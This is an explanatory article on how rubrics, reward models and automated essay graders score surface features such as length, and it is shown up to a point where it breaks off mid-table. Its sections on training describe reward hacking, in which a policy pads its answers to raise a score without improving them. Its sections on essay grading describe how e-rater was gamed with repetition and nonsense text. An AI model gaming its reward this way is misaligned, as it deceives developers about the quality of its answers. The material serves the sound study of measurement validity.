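# Rating rubrics and reward models that score surface features of AI outputs

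## What a score of an AI answer is meant to measure

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can answer the same question in many ways. Developers need to tell better answers from worse ones to compare and train models, but reading every answer by hand is too slow, so they leave most of the scoring to software. Two methods are widely used. In one, the software checks an answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted. In the other, a reward model gives the answer a single number. A reward model is a language model that has learned to score answers from choices between them made by people or an AI judge.

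Both methods often respond to surface features, which are properties of an answer that one can detect without judging whether it is right or useful, such as its length, headings, tone, or use of a certain phrase. These features are easy to check, and in many collections of answers they correlate with quality. Whether they are a sound basis for a score depends on why they correlate with it. Psychologists and educational testers had worked on that problem for decades before language models existed, and most of the concepts below come from them.

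### Scoring by rubric

Some rubric criteria reward content that a good answer should contain, such as a warning that a medicine causes drowsiness. Others penalise content that it should avoid, such as a dose above the safe maximum. A second language model, the verifier, reads the answer and decides on each criterion. Write $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$, positive for wanted content and negative for unwanted content. Set $s_i = 1$ if the answer contains the wanted content or avoids the unwanted content, and $s_i = 0$ otherwise. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

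$$S = \frac{\sum_i |w_i|\, s_i}{\sum_i |w_i|}$$

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights +5, +3 and −2. An answer that meets the +5 criterion, misses the +3 criterion and avoids the −2 fault earns 5 + 0 + 2 points out of 10, a score of 0.7. Conventions vary. Another scheme might give no credit for avoiding a fault, subtract 2 for committing it and divide by the positive weights alone, which would give the same answer a score of 5/8, or 0.625. When avoiding a fault earns credit, even an empty answer scores 0.2.

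### Scoring by reward model

A reward model starts from comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The usual statistical account of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, presents as a deliberately minimal one. It assigns each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the gap between two rewards:

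$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

With no gap the probability is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable. With $\sigma$ for the function on the right-hand side above, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, it minimises the average of

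$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all recorded pairs. If the model puts the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it puts the chosen answer one point below, the loss is 1.31, so pairs in the wrong order weigh more heavily in the next adjustment.

Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities in this scheme, so a raw reward is no evidence that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The data also don't include the raters' reasons. In an example from Zhao, a rater compares two answers to a medical question and chooses the more cautious one over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The choice doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity, or how the same rater would compare two longer answers. If careful answers in the data also tend to be longer, a model that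 rewards length will fit the choices almost as well as one that rewards care.

Reinforcement learning turns either kind of score into a training signal. The model in training, or policy, writes answers; the scorer rates them; an update then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The origin of the number makes no difference to the procedure. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and the metrics that researchers use for evaluation do the same task, since both take in generated text and return a measure of how good it is, and he describes rubric scores as a popular form of reward. To keep the policy from drifting into strange text, trainers usually subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this stage. With $\beta$ as the price of that distance, the ideal policy is

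$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. A one-point scoring error multiplies the probability by as much as a real one-point difference in quality.

### Objective, surface, quality, satisfaction

Whether a criterion is objective is separate from whether it concerns a surface feature, though discussions of scoring often confuse the two. A criterion is objective if different scorers reliably agree on it. "The answer has fewer than 100 words" is objective and concerns a surface feature. "The answer gives the right dose for a child of 12 kilograms" is also objective, since pharmacists will agree about it, but it doesn't concern a surface feature, because scorers need to know whether the dose is right. Tone is a surface feature,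 but readers may well disagree about it.

Quality is how well an answer does what the prompt calls for, meaning whether it is true, relevant and usable. Satisfaction is how the person who asked reacts to the answer, as shown by a rating or a choice. Someone may resent an excellent answer that says their business plan will probably fail, or like a poor answer that flatters them. Either quality or satisfaction can be the construct, which is what a score is meant to measure, but evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the other, so anyone defending a score needs to say which one it represents.

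The central question is whether scoring answers by surface features presupposes a link between those features and the quality or satisfaction that raters care about. If it does, the next questions are when that link holds and whether a learned model or a fixed rubric better ensures that it holds.

### Three kinds of link

A feature can bear on quality in three ways.

- By definition: the user asked for 100 words, so having 100 words is part of what makes the answer good.
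- By cause: a worked example helps the reader to understand, so adding one improves the answer.
- By correlation only: in some collection of answers the good ones happened to be longer, perhaps because the writers who knew more also wrote more.

The same feature can relate to quality in any of these ways, depending on the prompt. Length, for example, can be part of the request, a by-product of including a helpful example, or only a sign that the author knows the subject. The causal and correlational cases look alike in finished answers, but changing the feature on purpose shows the difference. Cutting an essay to the length its reader asked for improves it, at least in that respect. Adding an example improves an answer only if it helps the reader, which is probably true of the first example and doubtful of the tenth. Padding an ignorant answer to the length of a knowledgeable one doesn't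 improve it.

Not every score built on features presupposes one of these links. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester reports only the correlation and the conditions of the experiment, it makes no sense to ask for rival interpretations, because the tester hasn't offered one. It begins to make sense once the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety. Similarly, a program's report that an answer has 412 words and three headings is purely descriptive and presupposes nothing about quality.

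This reply works only until somebody uses the count. Anyone who ranks the 412-word answer above a 250-word answer because it is longer, and calls the result a ranking of helpfulness, needs to explain how length is linked to helpfulness. How strong the link must be depends on the use. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but whose block test may predict something he does care about. A correlation is enough for choosing among applicants as they are, and ranking existing answers likewise requires only some link between the feature and helpfulness. Training produces new answers with more of the feature than the old ones had, so it requires a link that still holds when the feature is deliberately changed. Definitional links still hold, and causal links hold within limits, but there is no general reason to expect a bare correlation to hold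 at all.

### The lens model of judgement

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people perceive things such as an object's size from signs that are each unreliable. His lens model, which grew out of an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider, treats those signs as a lens through which a person views something they cannot see directly. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Brunswik's student Hammond with pioneering the model's use for clinical judgement. It has since spread to fields from weather forecasting to accounting.

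*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a judge uses cues to form a judgement of the criterion, the hidden quantity the judge wants to know. A cue's ecological validity is the strength of its relation to the criterion, and its utilisation is the strength of its relation to the judgement. The judge's achievement is the correlation between judgement and criterion. Hammond and his co-workers described the cues as "surface" and the criterion as "depth". They called the region between the two the zone of ambiguity, because an effect may have several causes and a cause several effects. For an AI answer, helpfulness is the criterion, length and headings are cues, and the score is the judgement.

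In an early application in 1955, Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four factors in their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with scores on a standard IQ test. The median achievement was 0.47, so the clinicians were getting some information about IQ from the responses but missed a good deal.

Later work split achievement into parts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain the lens model equation, which starts from two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the criterion and one predicting the judgement:

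$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Here $r_a$ is achievement, $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the criterion, $R_s$ is how consistently the judge follows their own weighting of the cues, and $G$ is how closely that weighting matches the correct one. $C$ reflects whatever both regressions leave out, such as a cue the investigators did not record. Across 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers, Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean achievement of 0.55, with averages of 0.81 for matching ($G$), 0.79 for predictability ($R_e$), 0.80 for consistency ($R_s$) and only 0.05 for $C$. Matching was worse in tasks with more than three cues (0.71, against 0.88 in tasks with fewer), and a reader of a long AI answer has many more than three cues.

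If a scorer uses only surface features and applies its weights with perfect consistency, the equation's second term is zero and achievement cannot exceed $R_e$. For example, if all the surface features together correlate 0.6 with quality, no choice of weights can raise the score's correlation with quality above 0.6, whether the weights come from a committee or from a million comparisons. A higher correlation requires other cues, such as whether the claims are true.

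Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated that replacing each judge with a regression model of that judge would raise mean accuracy to 0.64, because the model applies the judge's own weighting without lapses. A reward model is also a model of its raters, though far more flexible than a linear regression, so it may outdo a single rater. But the gain comes only from consistency. If the raters give length too much weight, a faithful model of them will do so every time. A rubric uses its author's weights instead of the raters', so $G$ still has to be checked for those weights.

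### Construct validity

All of this assumes that somebody has a measure of the criterion, and helpfulness has no obvious one. Cronbach and Meehl argued that testers need construct validation whenever they read a score as a measure of some quality that no available criterion fully defines. The tester treats that reading as a scientific hypothesis, works out what should be true if the score measures the quality, checks whether it is true, and rules out rival explanations. In the sweating example, suppose the test also correlates with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Those results would support reading the score as a measure of anxiety rather than academic aspiration.

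Human ratings are the usual stand-in criterion for the quality of AI answers, and a warning in Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 paper applies to them. To test whether counting the dots on a drawing task indicates "compulsive rigidity", a researcher might use psychiatrists' ratings as the criterion. But a psychiatrist may have rated a patient as rigid because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter, which is not obviously a better sample of rigidity than counting dots. Similarly, if human raters of AI answers rely on length and neat formatting, an automatic scorer may agree with them only because it uses the same cues. A score can still, in principle, become a better standard than the ratings it was first checked against. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched their sense of hot and cold, but the readings proved more regular than that sense and eventually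 replaced it as the standard. Helpfulness scores so far lack a theory that explains them as the theory of heat explains why the mercury in a thermometer moves.

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick names two major threats to a measure's validity. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment is too narrow and leaves out part of the construct. A medical rubric has this fault if it checks for six facts but ignores whether a frightened parent could follow the answer. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something outside the construct affects the scores. Scores can be too high, as when a reward model rewards length, or too low, as when a verifier misses a correct fact in unusual wording. Messick holds that both threats operate in all assessments. Reducing one can easily worsen the other, because adding criteria to a narrow rubric also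 adds ways for irrelevant features to affect the scores.

He also concedes that people often disagree about what is "irrelevant". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas might count as contamination in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the broader construct of "mathematical power" in the American curriculum standards he cites. The same disagreement arises over formatting. A bulleted list is part of quality if helpfulness includes ease of reading, but noise if only correctness matters. Statistics can't settle this, so the designers of the score have to decide what they mean by helpfulness and state their definition.

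Messick treats validity as a property of what scores mean and how people act on them, not of the test itself. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure in which one writes out the inferences and assumptions that lead from responses to the interpretation and use of the score, then examines whether each is plausible. For a rubric used as a training reward, the assumptions might be that the verifier detects a fact when it is there, that the listed facts cover what matters in questions of this type, that the weights reflect how much each fact matters, that what holds for the trial prompts holds for other prompts, and that all of this stays true once a policy trains on the score. A developer may have excellent evidence for the verifier's accuracy and none for the last assumption, and writing the assumptions out makes that gap hard to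 overlook.

### Why agreement between scorers is not enough

Reliability is the consistency of a score, and validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure. Two programs that count words will agree on any text, but their agreement doesn't show that longer answers are better. The difference between reliability and validity is easy to overlook when the scorers are language models that give plausible reasons for their verdicts.

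*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests seven LLM judges, which are language models that rate the output of other models, in four domains. The experimenters made small edits to the texts. A good judge should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the construct and respond when an edit changes it, and human annotators confirmed which edits had changed it. At comparable levels of steadiness (0.90 or more), the judges scored 0.945 for keeping the verdict and 0.319 for responding to real change. A judge that returned the same verdict for everything would be perfectly steady, so the first score means little without the second.

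Agreement between several capable judges does not show that a score measures what it is meant to measure, because the judges may share a mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents in which the researchers wanted to count the falsehoods that an agent asserted. Their judge counted any statement incompatible with the truth, including an agent's reports of a teammate's errors. Three capable judges reproduced the fault when the researchers scored their labels in the original way, because the fault lay in the question and not in the judges' competence. The misplaced counts were more common under one of the conditions that the study compared, so they biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

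Gehrmann tested how well models judge whether a summary of a news article is attributable to the article. Two strong reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of judgements, above the 73% reported for human raters. No model matched the human labels more than about 74% of the time. Gehrmann takes the high agreement between models as a sign that they rely on similar features. Some of the mismatch with the human labels may be due to the labels themselves, since the raters often disagreed with each other, but the 89% agreement still doesn't measure the models' accuracy.

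Judges can agree closely even when the rating scale is faulty. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech. The models agreed well on the item about violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the steps of its answer scale were out of order, so a higher category did not consistently require a more hateful comment. Some reliability statistics do not describe the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) examines KR-20, a classic index of consistency across yes-or-no items, as applied to rubric verdicts. In its example, KR-20 was 0.52, and a scorer that made no errors would have produced the same value, because the index mostly reflected which answers were in the collection. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software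 Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) take the sensible position that agreement among several judges and sources raises confidence but does not prove any one judge valid.

### From selecting answers to training on the score

A cue with only a correlational link to quality can still be useful, and a worked example shows how much. Measure both the cue $X$ and the quality $Q$ in standard deviations from their averages, and assume that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.5. A model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and a program keeps the one with the most of the cue. On average the largest of 16 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Each standard deviation of the cue predicts half a standard deviation of quality, so the expected gain is

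$$0.5 \times 1.77 \approx 0.88$$

standard deviations of quality. A perfect judge would gain 1.77. Half of the possible improvement, from something as crude as a word count, is a good return, although about one pick in six will still be worse than the average answer.

The correlation in this calculation has to hold among answers to the same prompt. A correlation across a whole data set can come from differences between prompts, for instance if easy questions draw answers that are both better and longer. It then doesn't help in choosing among 16 answers to one question, which is an example of best-of-N selection. This may partly explain a result from Landesberg, cited in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, that overall agreement between judge and humans can mispredict the quality of best-of-N selection.

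Selection works because the model wrote the answers without regard to the cue, so whatever made the better ones longer still applies. Training changes how the model writes. Suppose the policy learns to add filler that lengthens every answer by three standard deviations. The old relation predicts a gain of 1.5 standard deviations in quality, but the actual gain is zero, or less if the filler obscures the main point. The correlation between length and quality among the padded answers is still exactly 0.5, because adding the same amount to each answer doesn't change the differences in length between them. A developer who measured the correlation again would therefore not detect the problem. If the policy instead pads by varying amounts unrelated to quality, with a standard deviation of 2, the correlation falls to $0.5/\sqrt{1+2^2} \approx 0.22$, and picking the longest of 16 answers improves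 quality by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

The penalty for leaving the reference policy helps less in practice than in theory. In theory, the ideal policy in the formula above only reweights answers that the reference policy could already write, so the relation between cue and quality would stay intact, and in the normal example average quality would rise by $0.5/\beta$. But a relation that holds among ordinary answers may not hold among extreme ones, and many of the longest texts a model can write repeat themselves. Practical methods also only approximate the ideal policy, as Zhao notes, by sampling answers and adjusting the model step by step. The model will probably learn to pad its answers before it learns more pharmacology, because padding raises the score on every prompt at once, while learning pharmacology raises it slowly and on only a few.

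Goodhart's law, in Gehrmann's wording, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. In training, this takes the form of reward hacking, where optimisation raises the score while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. People sometimes apply the term too broadly. A scorer that correlates poorly with quality is a bad scorer, but there is no hacking until somebody optimises against it. It is also not hacking when a policy's answers grow longer and better together. Gehrmann recounts an early case in which systems trained to maximise word overlap with a reference text produced the relevant words without fluent sentences, and reports that the problem shrank considerably when measures of similar meaning replaced measures of shared words.

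To show that reward hacking has occurred, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the same cue as the score. This makes length bias in reward models hard to study with raters who may also favour length. The oldest large test of scoring by surface cues such as length is computer grading of student essays, where human graders had already marked the same essays.

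## Grading student essays by countable features

Ellis Page taught high-school English before he became an educational researcher, and he remembered spending whole weekends marking papers, sometimes 150 from a single assignment. In *Project Essay Grade: PEG* (2003), a chapter on the history of his work, he argues that students learn to write by writing, and that schools assign little of it because somebody has to grade it. In December 1964 he and his colleagues at the University of Connecticut began Project Essay Grade (PEG), the first attempt to have a computer do the grading. The College Board, which was grading hundreds of thousands of essays a year by hand, provided the first funding.

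### Trins and proxes

Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, coined two terms to distinguish what interests a human judge from what a computer can measure. A trin is a quality of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as aptness of word choice, which computers of the 1960s could not assess. A prox is anything the computer can measure that approximates a trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words, which a computer could calculate by looking words up in a list. In the terms of the lens model, proxes are cues.

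The first trial went in six steps.

1. At least four teachers independently graded each of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12 at one American high school. Their overall grades stood in for the trins.
2. The researchers guessed which features might go with high grades and kept those that a computer could count.
3. They wrote programs to count them.
4. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards.
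5. The computer counted the features sentence by sentence and totalled them for each essay.
6. A multiple regression found the weights that best predicted the human grades.

The regression works on standardised quantities. If $z_j$ is the value of prox $j$, in standard deviations from its average, the predicted grade is

$$\hat g = \sum_j \beta_j z_j$$

and the procedure picks the weights $\beta_j$ that make the squared gaps between $\hat g$ and the average human grade as small as possible. With 30 proxes, the predicted grades correlated .71 with the teachers' grades.

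Page published the correlation $r_j$ and weight $\beta_j$ of every prox, so readers can work out how the multiple correlation of .71 arose. In a regression of this type, the squared multiple correlation equals the sum of the products $\beta_j r_j$. For Page's 30 proxes, the sum is .504, which is .71 squared.

| Prox | Correlation with grade | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | .53 | .30 | .159 |
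| Essay length in words | .32 | .32 | .102 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 | .061 |
| Words on a list of common words | −.48 | −.07 | .034 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 | .031 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 | .027 |
| The other 24 proxes together | | | .090 |

Nearly two-thirds of the explained variance comes from the length of the essay and the length of its words, while paragraph count, semicolons and the presence of a title contribute almost nothing. That overall pattern is clear enough, but the split between overlapping proxies is somewhat arbitrary. Common words, for instance, have a strong correlation but a tiny weight, probably because essays with few common words also have long words, and the regression already includes word length.

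Thirty weights fitted to a small set of essays will partly fit chance patterns in that set. Page therefore fitted the weights on 138 essays and used them to grade 138 essays by other students. Four teachers also graded the second set, and Page printed the correlations among all five graders under the heading "Which One is the Computer?" His later chapter identifies the computer as Judge C. Its grades correlated .50 on average with the teachers' grades, and the teachers' grades correlated .55 on average with one another. One teacher's grades correlated only .51 on average with those of the other three, so the computer agreed with the teachers about as well as the least typical teacher did.

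In 1966 Page had 32 English teachers rate 256 essays on ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers rating each essay, and tried to predict the ratings from the same 30 proxes. After a correction for the number of predictors, the correlation was .66 for creativity and .64 for mechanics, although critics had predicted that the machine might manage spelling but would fail on originality. The teachers agreed less about creativity (reliability .72) than about mechanics (.85). To adjust for this, each correlation can be divided by the square root of the reliability, which gives .78 for creativity and .69 for mechanics. Page attributed the apparent difficulty with creativity to the human ratings, not the program.

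The program may have predicted the teachers' creativity ratings because those ratings were largely overall grades. Page's later chapter reports that ratings of different traits tend to correlate highly, because many judges form one overall opinion of an essay and apply it to every trait. If that happened here, a program that predicts overall grades would predict creativity ratings too, whether or not commas and long words have anything to do with originality.

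### The case for the machine

Page held that human judges define the quality of an essay, because no higher standard exists. A single judge is erratic and may be biased, but the average of many judges approaches a "true" rating. In his view, a program that predicts that average does the grader's job, even if it doesn't work the way a reader does. Page compared proxes, the countable features his program used, to the observed variables from which social scientists estimate hidden ones. A questionnaire answer, for example, can help estimate an attitude without resembling it.

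The evidence improved when Page revived the project in the personal computer era. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs many American admission and licensing tests, gave him a blind trial using essays from Praxis, its test for prospective teachers. According to Education Week (1995), ETS supplied 1,314 essays, and Page's team used 1,014 of them to tune the program. On the remaining 300, PEG's scores had an average correlation of .74 with those of each of six human judges, compared with about .65 between pairs of judges.

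A program can agree with judges better than they agree with each other because each judge's grade combines a view the judges share with that judge's own noise. A program fitted to many judges learns mainly the shared view. If any two judges correlate .65 and their noise is independent, a program that reproduced the shared view perfectly would correlate $\sqrt{.65} \approx .81$ with each of them. PEG reached .74, so it correlated about .92 with the shared view, a level very few measures in education reach.

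Page also reported that formulas fitted to essays from a national survey of students predicted the Praxis judgements with correlations above .80, though the topics and writers were different. He answered the worry about cheating by arguing that a typical PEG model used 30 to 40 variables, too many to coach at once, and that a writer who had mastered them all would probably be a good writer.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, at least for the 1960s version. A student didn't have to master 30 variables, because two or three had most of the weight. Making an essay two standard deviations longer, without changing the other counts, would have raised its predicted grade by 0.64 of a standard deviation of the teachers' grades.

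The .92 is only as good as the judges' shared view, because averaging over more judges does not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for longer essays. Chung and Baker, in a chapter of the book that contains Page's history, accept that automated systems can score essays as reliably as people but deny that high agreement with raters is necessarily compelling evidence of validity. ETS, in its bulletin *R&D Connections*, acknowledged that researchers knew little about what goes on in a rater's mind, and that this ignorance could undermine confidence in programs designed to emulate human ratings.

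### Writers who knew how the scoring worked

All of PEG's results came from students writing for human readers. The tougher tests used e-rater, which ETS has used to score essays since 1999. Like PEG, e-rater feeds measured features into a linear regression, but its developers chose features with clearer ties to writing (organisation, development, vocabulary, and errors of grammar and usage). Some of these ties are loose. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, points out that e-rater measured organisation and development by counting an essay's discourse units, which he equates with paragraphs, and averaging their length.

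ETS itself commissioned the first attempt to trick e-rater. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited experts in writing, language processing and related fields to write essays that they expected e-rater to score higher or lower than the essays deserved. The study measured each attempt's success by the gap between e-rater's score and the scores human graders gave. Writers found it easier to push e-rater's score too high than too low. They got inflated scores by repeating paragraphs over and over, and also by varying their sentence structure and adding transition phrases and sophisticated vocabulary. Powers and colleagues concluded that e-rater might not score accurately if used alone in a high-stakes test.

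Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted to know whether an essay needed any meaning to score well. In 2014 he and three undergraduates spent four weeks building the BABEL generator, which turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life". Perelman submitted 19 pairs of these essays to a website where ETS used e-rater to score practice essays for the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a test for admission to graduate school. The pairs' scores ranged from 4-4 to 6-6 on a scale of 1 to 6, and 16 of the 38 essays got a 6.

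Fourteen of those sixteen were 950 to 999 words long, just under the site's limit. Perelman reached that length by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. He contrasts them with the 271-word Gettysburg Address. According to Mark Shermis, a prominent advocate of automated scoring, several early programs gave the speech only 2s and 3s.

Perelman compares proxies to a private library. Someone with walls of books has probably read a lot, but an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot.

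BABEL shows that the scoring engine could give meaningless text a high score, but not that candidates could easily exploit this, since they can't run the generator during an exam. Bejar and colleagues at ETS ran a more realistic test. They replaced up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, as a candidate with a memorised list might do. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. Perelman replies that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Both results can be right, because the essays that scored a 6 were very long and had much more padded vocabulary than the ones Bejar's team altered.

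### The company's reply

ETS researchers accepted that e-rater overrated nonsense. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) repeated Perelman's experiment on a far larger scale. They used BABEL to generate 106,239 nonsense essays on 100 topics from five writing tasks, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version, with new measures of coherence and grammar, lowered many scores on three of the tasks but changed none on a task that asks English learners to compare two sources.

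As a remedy, they trained a classifier on e-rater's own features to separate BABEL essays from essays that candidates had written in good faith and that had similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back from training. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real examinations to see whether it would flag honest writers' work. The counts for the five tasks add up to 90 flagged essays, or about one in 4,800. The figure of 76 in the abstract covers only one task. Human graders had given all but one of the 90 the lowest score or judged them unscorable.

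The detector could achieve its perfect result without measuring whether a text makes sense, because BABEL's vocabulary is so extreme that its values on e-rater's measure of word rarity do not overlap with those of honest essays. Cahill and colleagues note that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text might be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure, the average similarity in meaning between all pairs of content words in an essay. It separated BABEL essays from honest ones well on four tasks, but the two groups overlapped considerably on the source-comparison task, where e-rater had scored BABEL essays most leniently.

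Perelman calls the BABEL detector a solution in search of a problem, because real candidates would use BABEL's methods rather than its output. He cites an ETS study in which e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China on average more than half a point higher than human raters did. The ETS researchers suggested, but did not show, that coaching was one possible reason. Candidates may memorise long, well-formed passages, which human raters mark down as partly off topic but e-rater does not. A BABEL detector would miss this kind of gaming.

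The stronger part of ETS's reply is that e-rater does not grade the GRE alone. According to the procedure Perelman quotes from ETS's website, a trained person scores each essay first. If e-rater's score is close to that person's, the candidate gets the average of the two. If it isn't, a second person reads the essay and the two human scores count instead. The first reader would fail a BABEL essay, but padding could still help a sensible one. If padding adds half a point to e-rater's score and nothing to the human score, the two may still be close enough to average, raising the grade by a quarter of a point. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes an alternative, the check score model, which compares e-rater's score with the assigned one. If e-rater is used only for that comparison, padding cannot raise a grade directly. In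 both procedures, the human reader judges meaning, which e-rater's features do not measure.

### How much the weights matter

PEG was partly designed by hand and partly learned. People chose the features, as the author of a rubric does, and a regression on human grades set the size and sign of each feature's weight. We can therefore ask whether the choice of features or their weighting mattered more.

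In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared regression with cruder formulas that standardise each predictor, choose its sign by common sense, and add the predictors with equal weight. On new cases the crude formulas often predicted about as well as the fitted ones, and sometimes better, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

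Page's correlations show why equal weights lose so little accuracy. Average word length correlates .51 with the grade and commas .34. If we assume for simplicity that the two are unrelated to each other, the best possible weights give a correlation of $\sqrt{.51^2 + .34^2} \approx .61$, and equal weights give $(.51 + .34)/\sqrt{2} \approx .60$. Choosing the wrong feature lowers the correlation far more. If we replace commas with the presence of a title, which correlates only .04, equal weighting yields .39, worse than word length alone. If we keep commas but mistakenly give them a minus sign, it yields .12.

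Page's colleague Dieter Paulus studied whether curved relations between grades and proxes, Page's term for countable features that stand in for writing quality, would improve the predictions. He concluded that much elaborate statistical optimisation might be a waste of time and that the major gains lay elsewhere. ETS later made its feature weights less dependent on human grades. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with a small set of features, whose modelling can be based entirely on expert judgement.

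Equal weights have limits. With 30 proxes, many of them nearly useless, somebody must first discard the useless ones, and a regression is a good way to find them. No weights can make up for what the features leave out. Shuffling an essay's paragraphs changes none of Page's 30 counts, so the grade stays the same even if the argument is ruined. Page admitted that his programs largely ignored order and sequence.

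### When a language model is the grader

A language model can grade an essay without anybody listing proxes for it, and it processes the words in order, so scrambled paragraphs can at least affect its grade. But nobody can look up its weight for length in a table, as they can for PEG. Comparing its grades with word counts won't reveal that weight either. Cahill and colleagues note a natural link between writing well under a time limit and writing at length, so even a grader that ignored length would tend to give longer essays better grades. Isolating the weight takes deliberate edits like those in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, such as lengthening an essay without improving it, or destroying its sense without changing its length.

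## What people say they want from AI answers and what they reward

In the essay studies, teachers and trained graders set the standard of quality. For AI answers, the standard is usually what ordinary users prefer. A developer can ask users what they value (their stated preferences) or watch what they choose or rate highly (what economists call their revealed preferences). Rubrics mostly start from stated preferences, such as "a good answer is factual and safe", and reward models start from revealed ones. If people don't reward what they say they want, rubrics and reward models will rank the same answers differently.

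*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), compares what people say they want from AI answers with how they rate them, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. PRISM's participants first used sliders to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they cared about attributes of AI answers, such as being "factual and informative". They then held up to seven conversations with AI models. In the first turn of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed seven of the attributes and 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 answers from 21 models.

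### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Pooling all the ratings could be misleading. Suppose one person asks for a recipe, gets answers of 40 and 80 words, and rates them 60 and 70. Another asks about abortion, gets answers of 100 and 140 words, and rates them 20 and 30, perhaps because they are a harsh rater. Across all four answers, longer ones tended to get lower ratings, even though each person rated their longer answer 10 points higher.

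Chen and colleagues therefore compared answers only with others that the same person had rated for the same prompt. They modelled a rating $s$ as

$$s = \alpha_c + \sum_k \beta_k x_k + \mu_m + \pi_p + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha_c$ is a constant for each conversation, $x_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the answer, $\mu_m$ is a term for the model that wrote it, $\pi_p$ is a term for its position on the screen, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The conversation constant accounts for whatever answers to the same prompt share, including the topic and the rater's harshness. The model term is needed because a model that writes better answers may also write longer ones, and without it the estimated effect of length would include that model's other strengths.

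Reward models learn from the same kind of comparison, but without the controls of an experiment. Two answers to the same prompt differ in many unmeasured ways, any of which could explain why one got a higher rating.

### What the ratings rewarded

A program measured twelve features of each answer. The researchers designed seven of them to match the seven attributes on the sliders. For "factual and informative", the program counted numbers and capitalised words per 100 words, and for "safe", it counted phrases such as "be careful" and "seek professional advice". The survey did not cover the other five, which included length, lists and headings, and refusal language such as "as an AI language model".

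| Feature | Rating points per standard deviation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 | 0.31 |
| Relevance (similarity in meaning to the prompt) | +3.69 | 0.19 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 | 0.19 |
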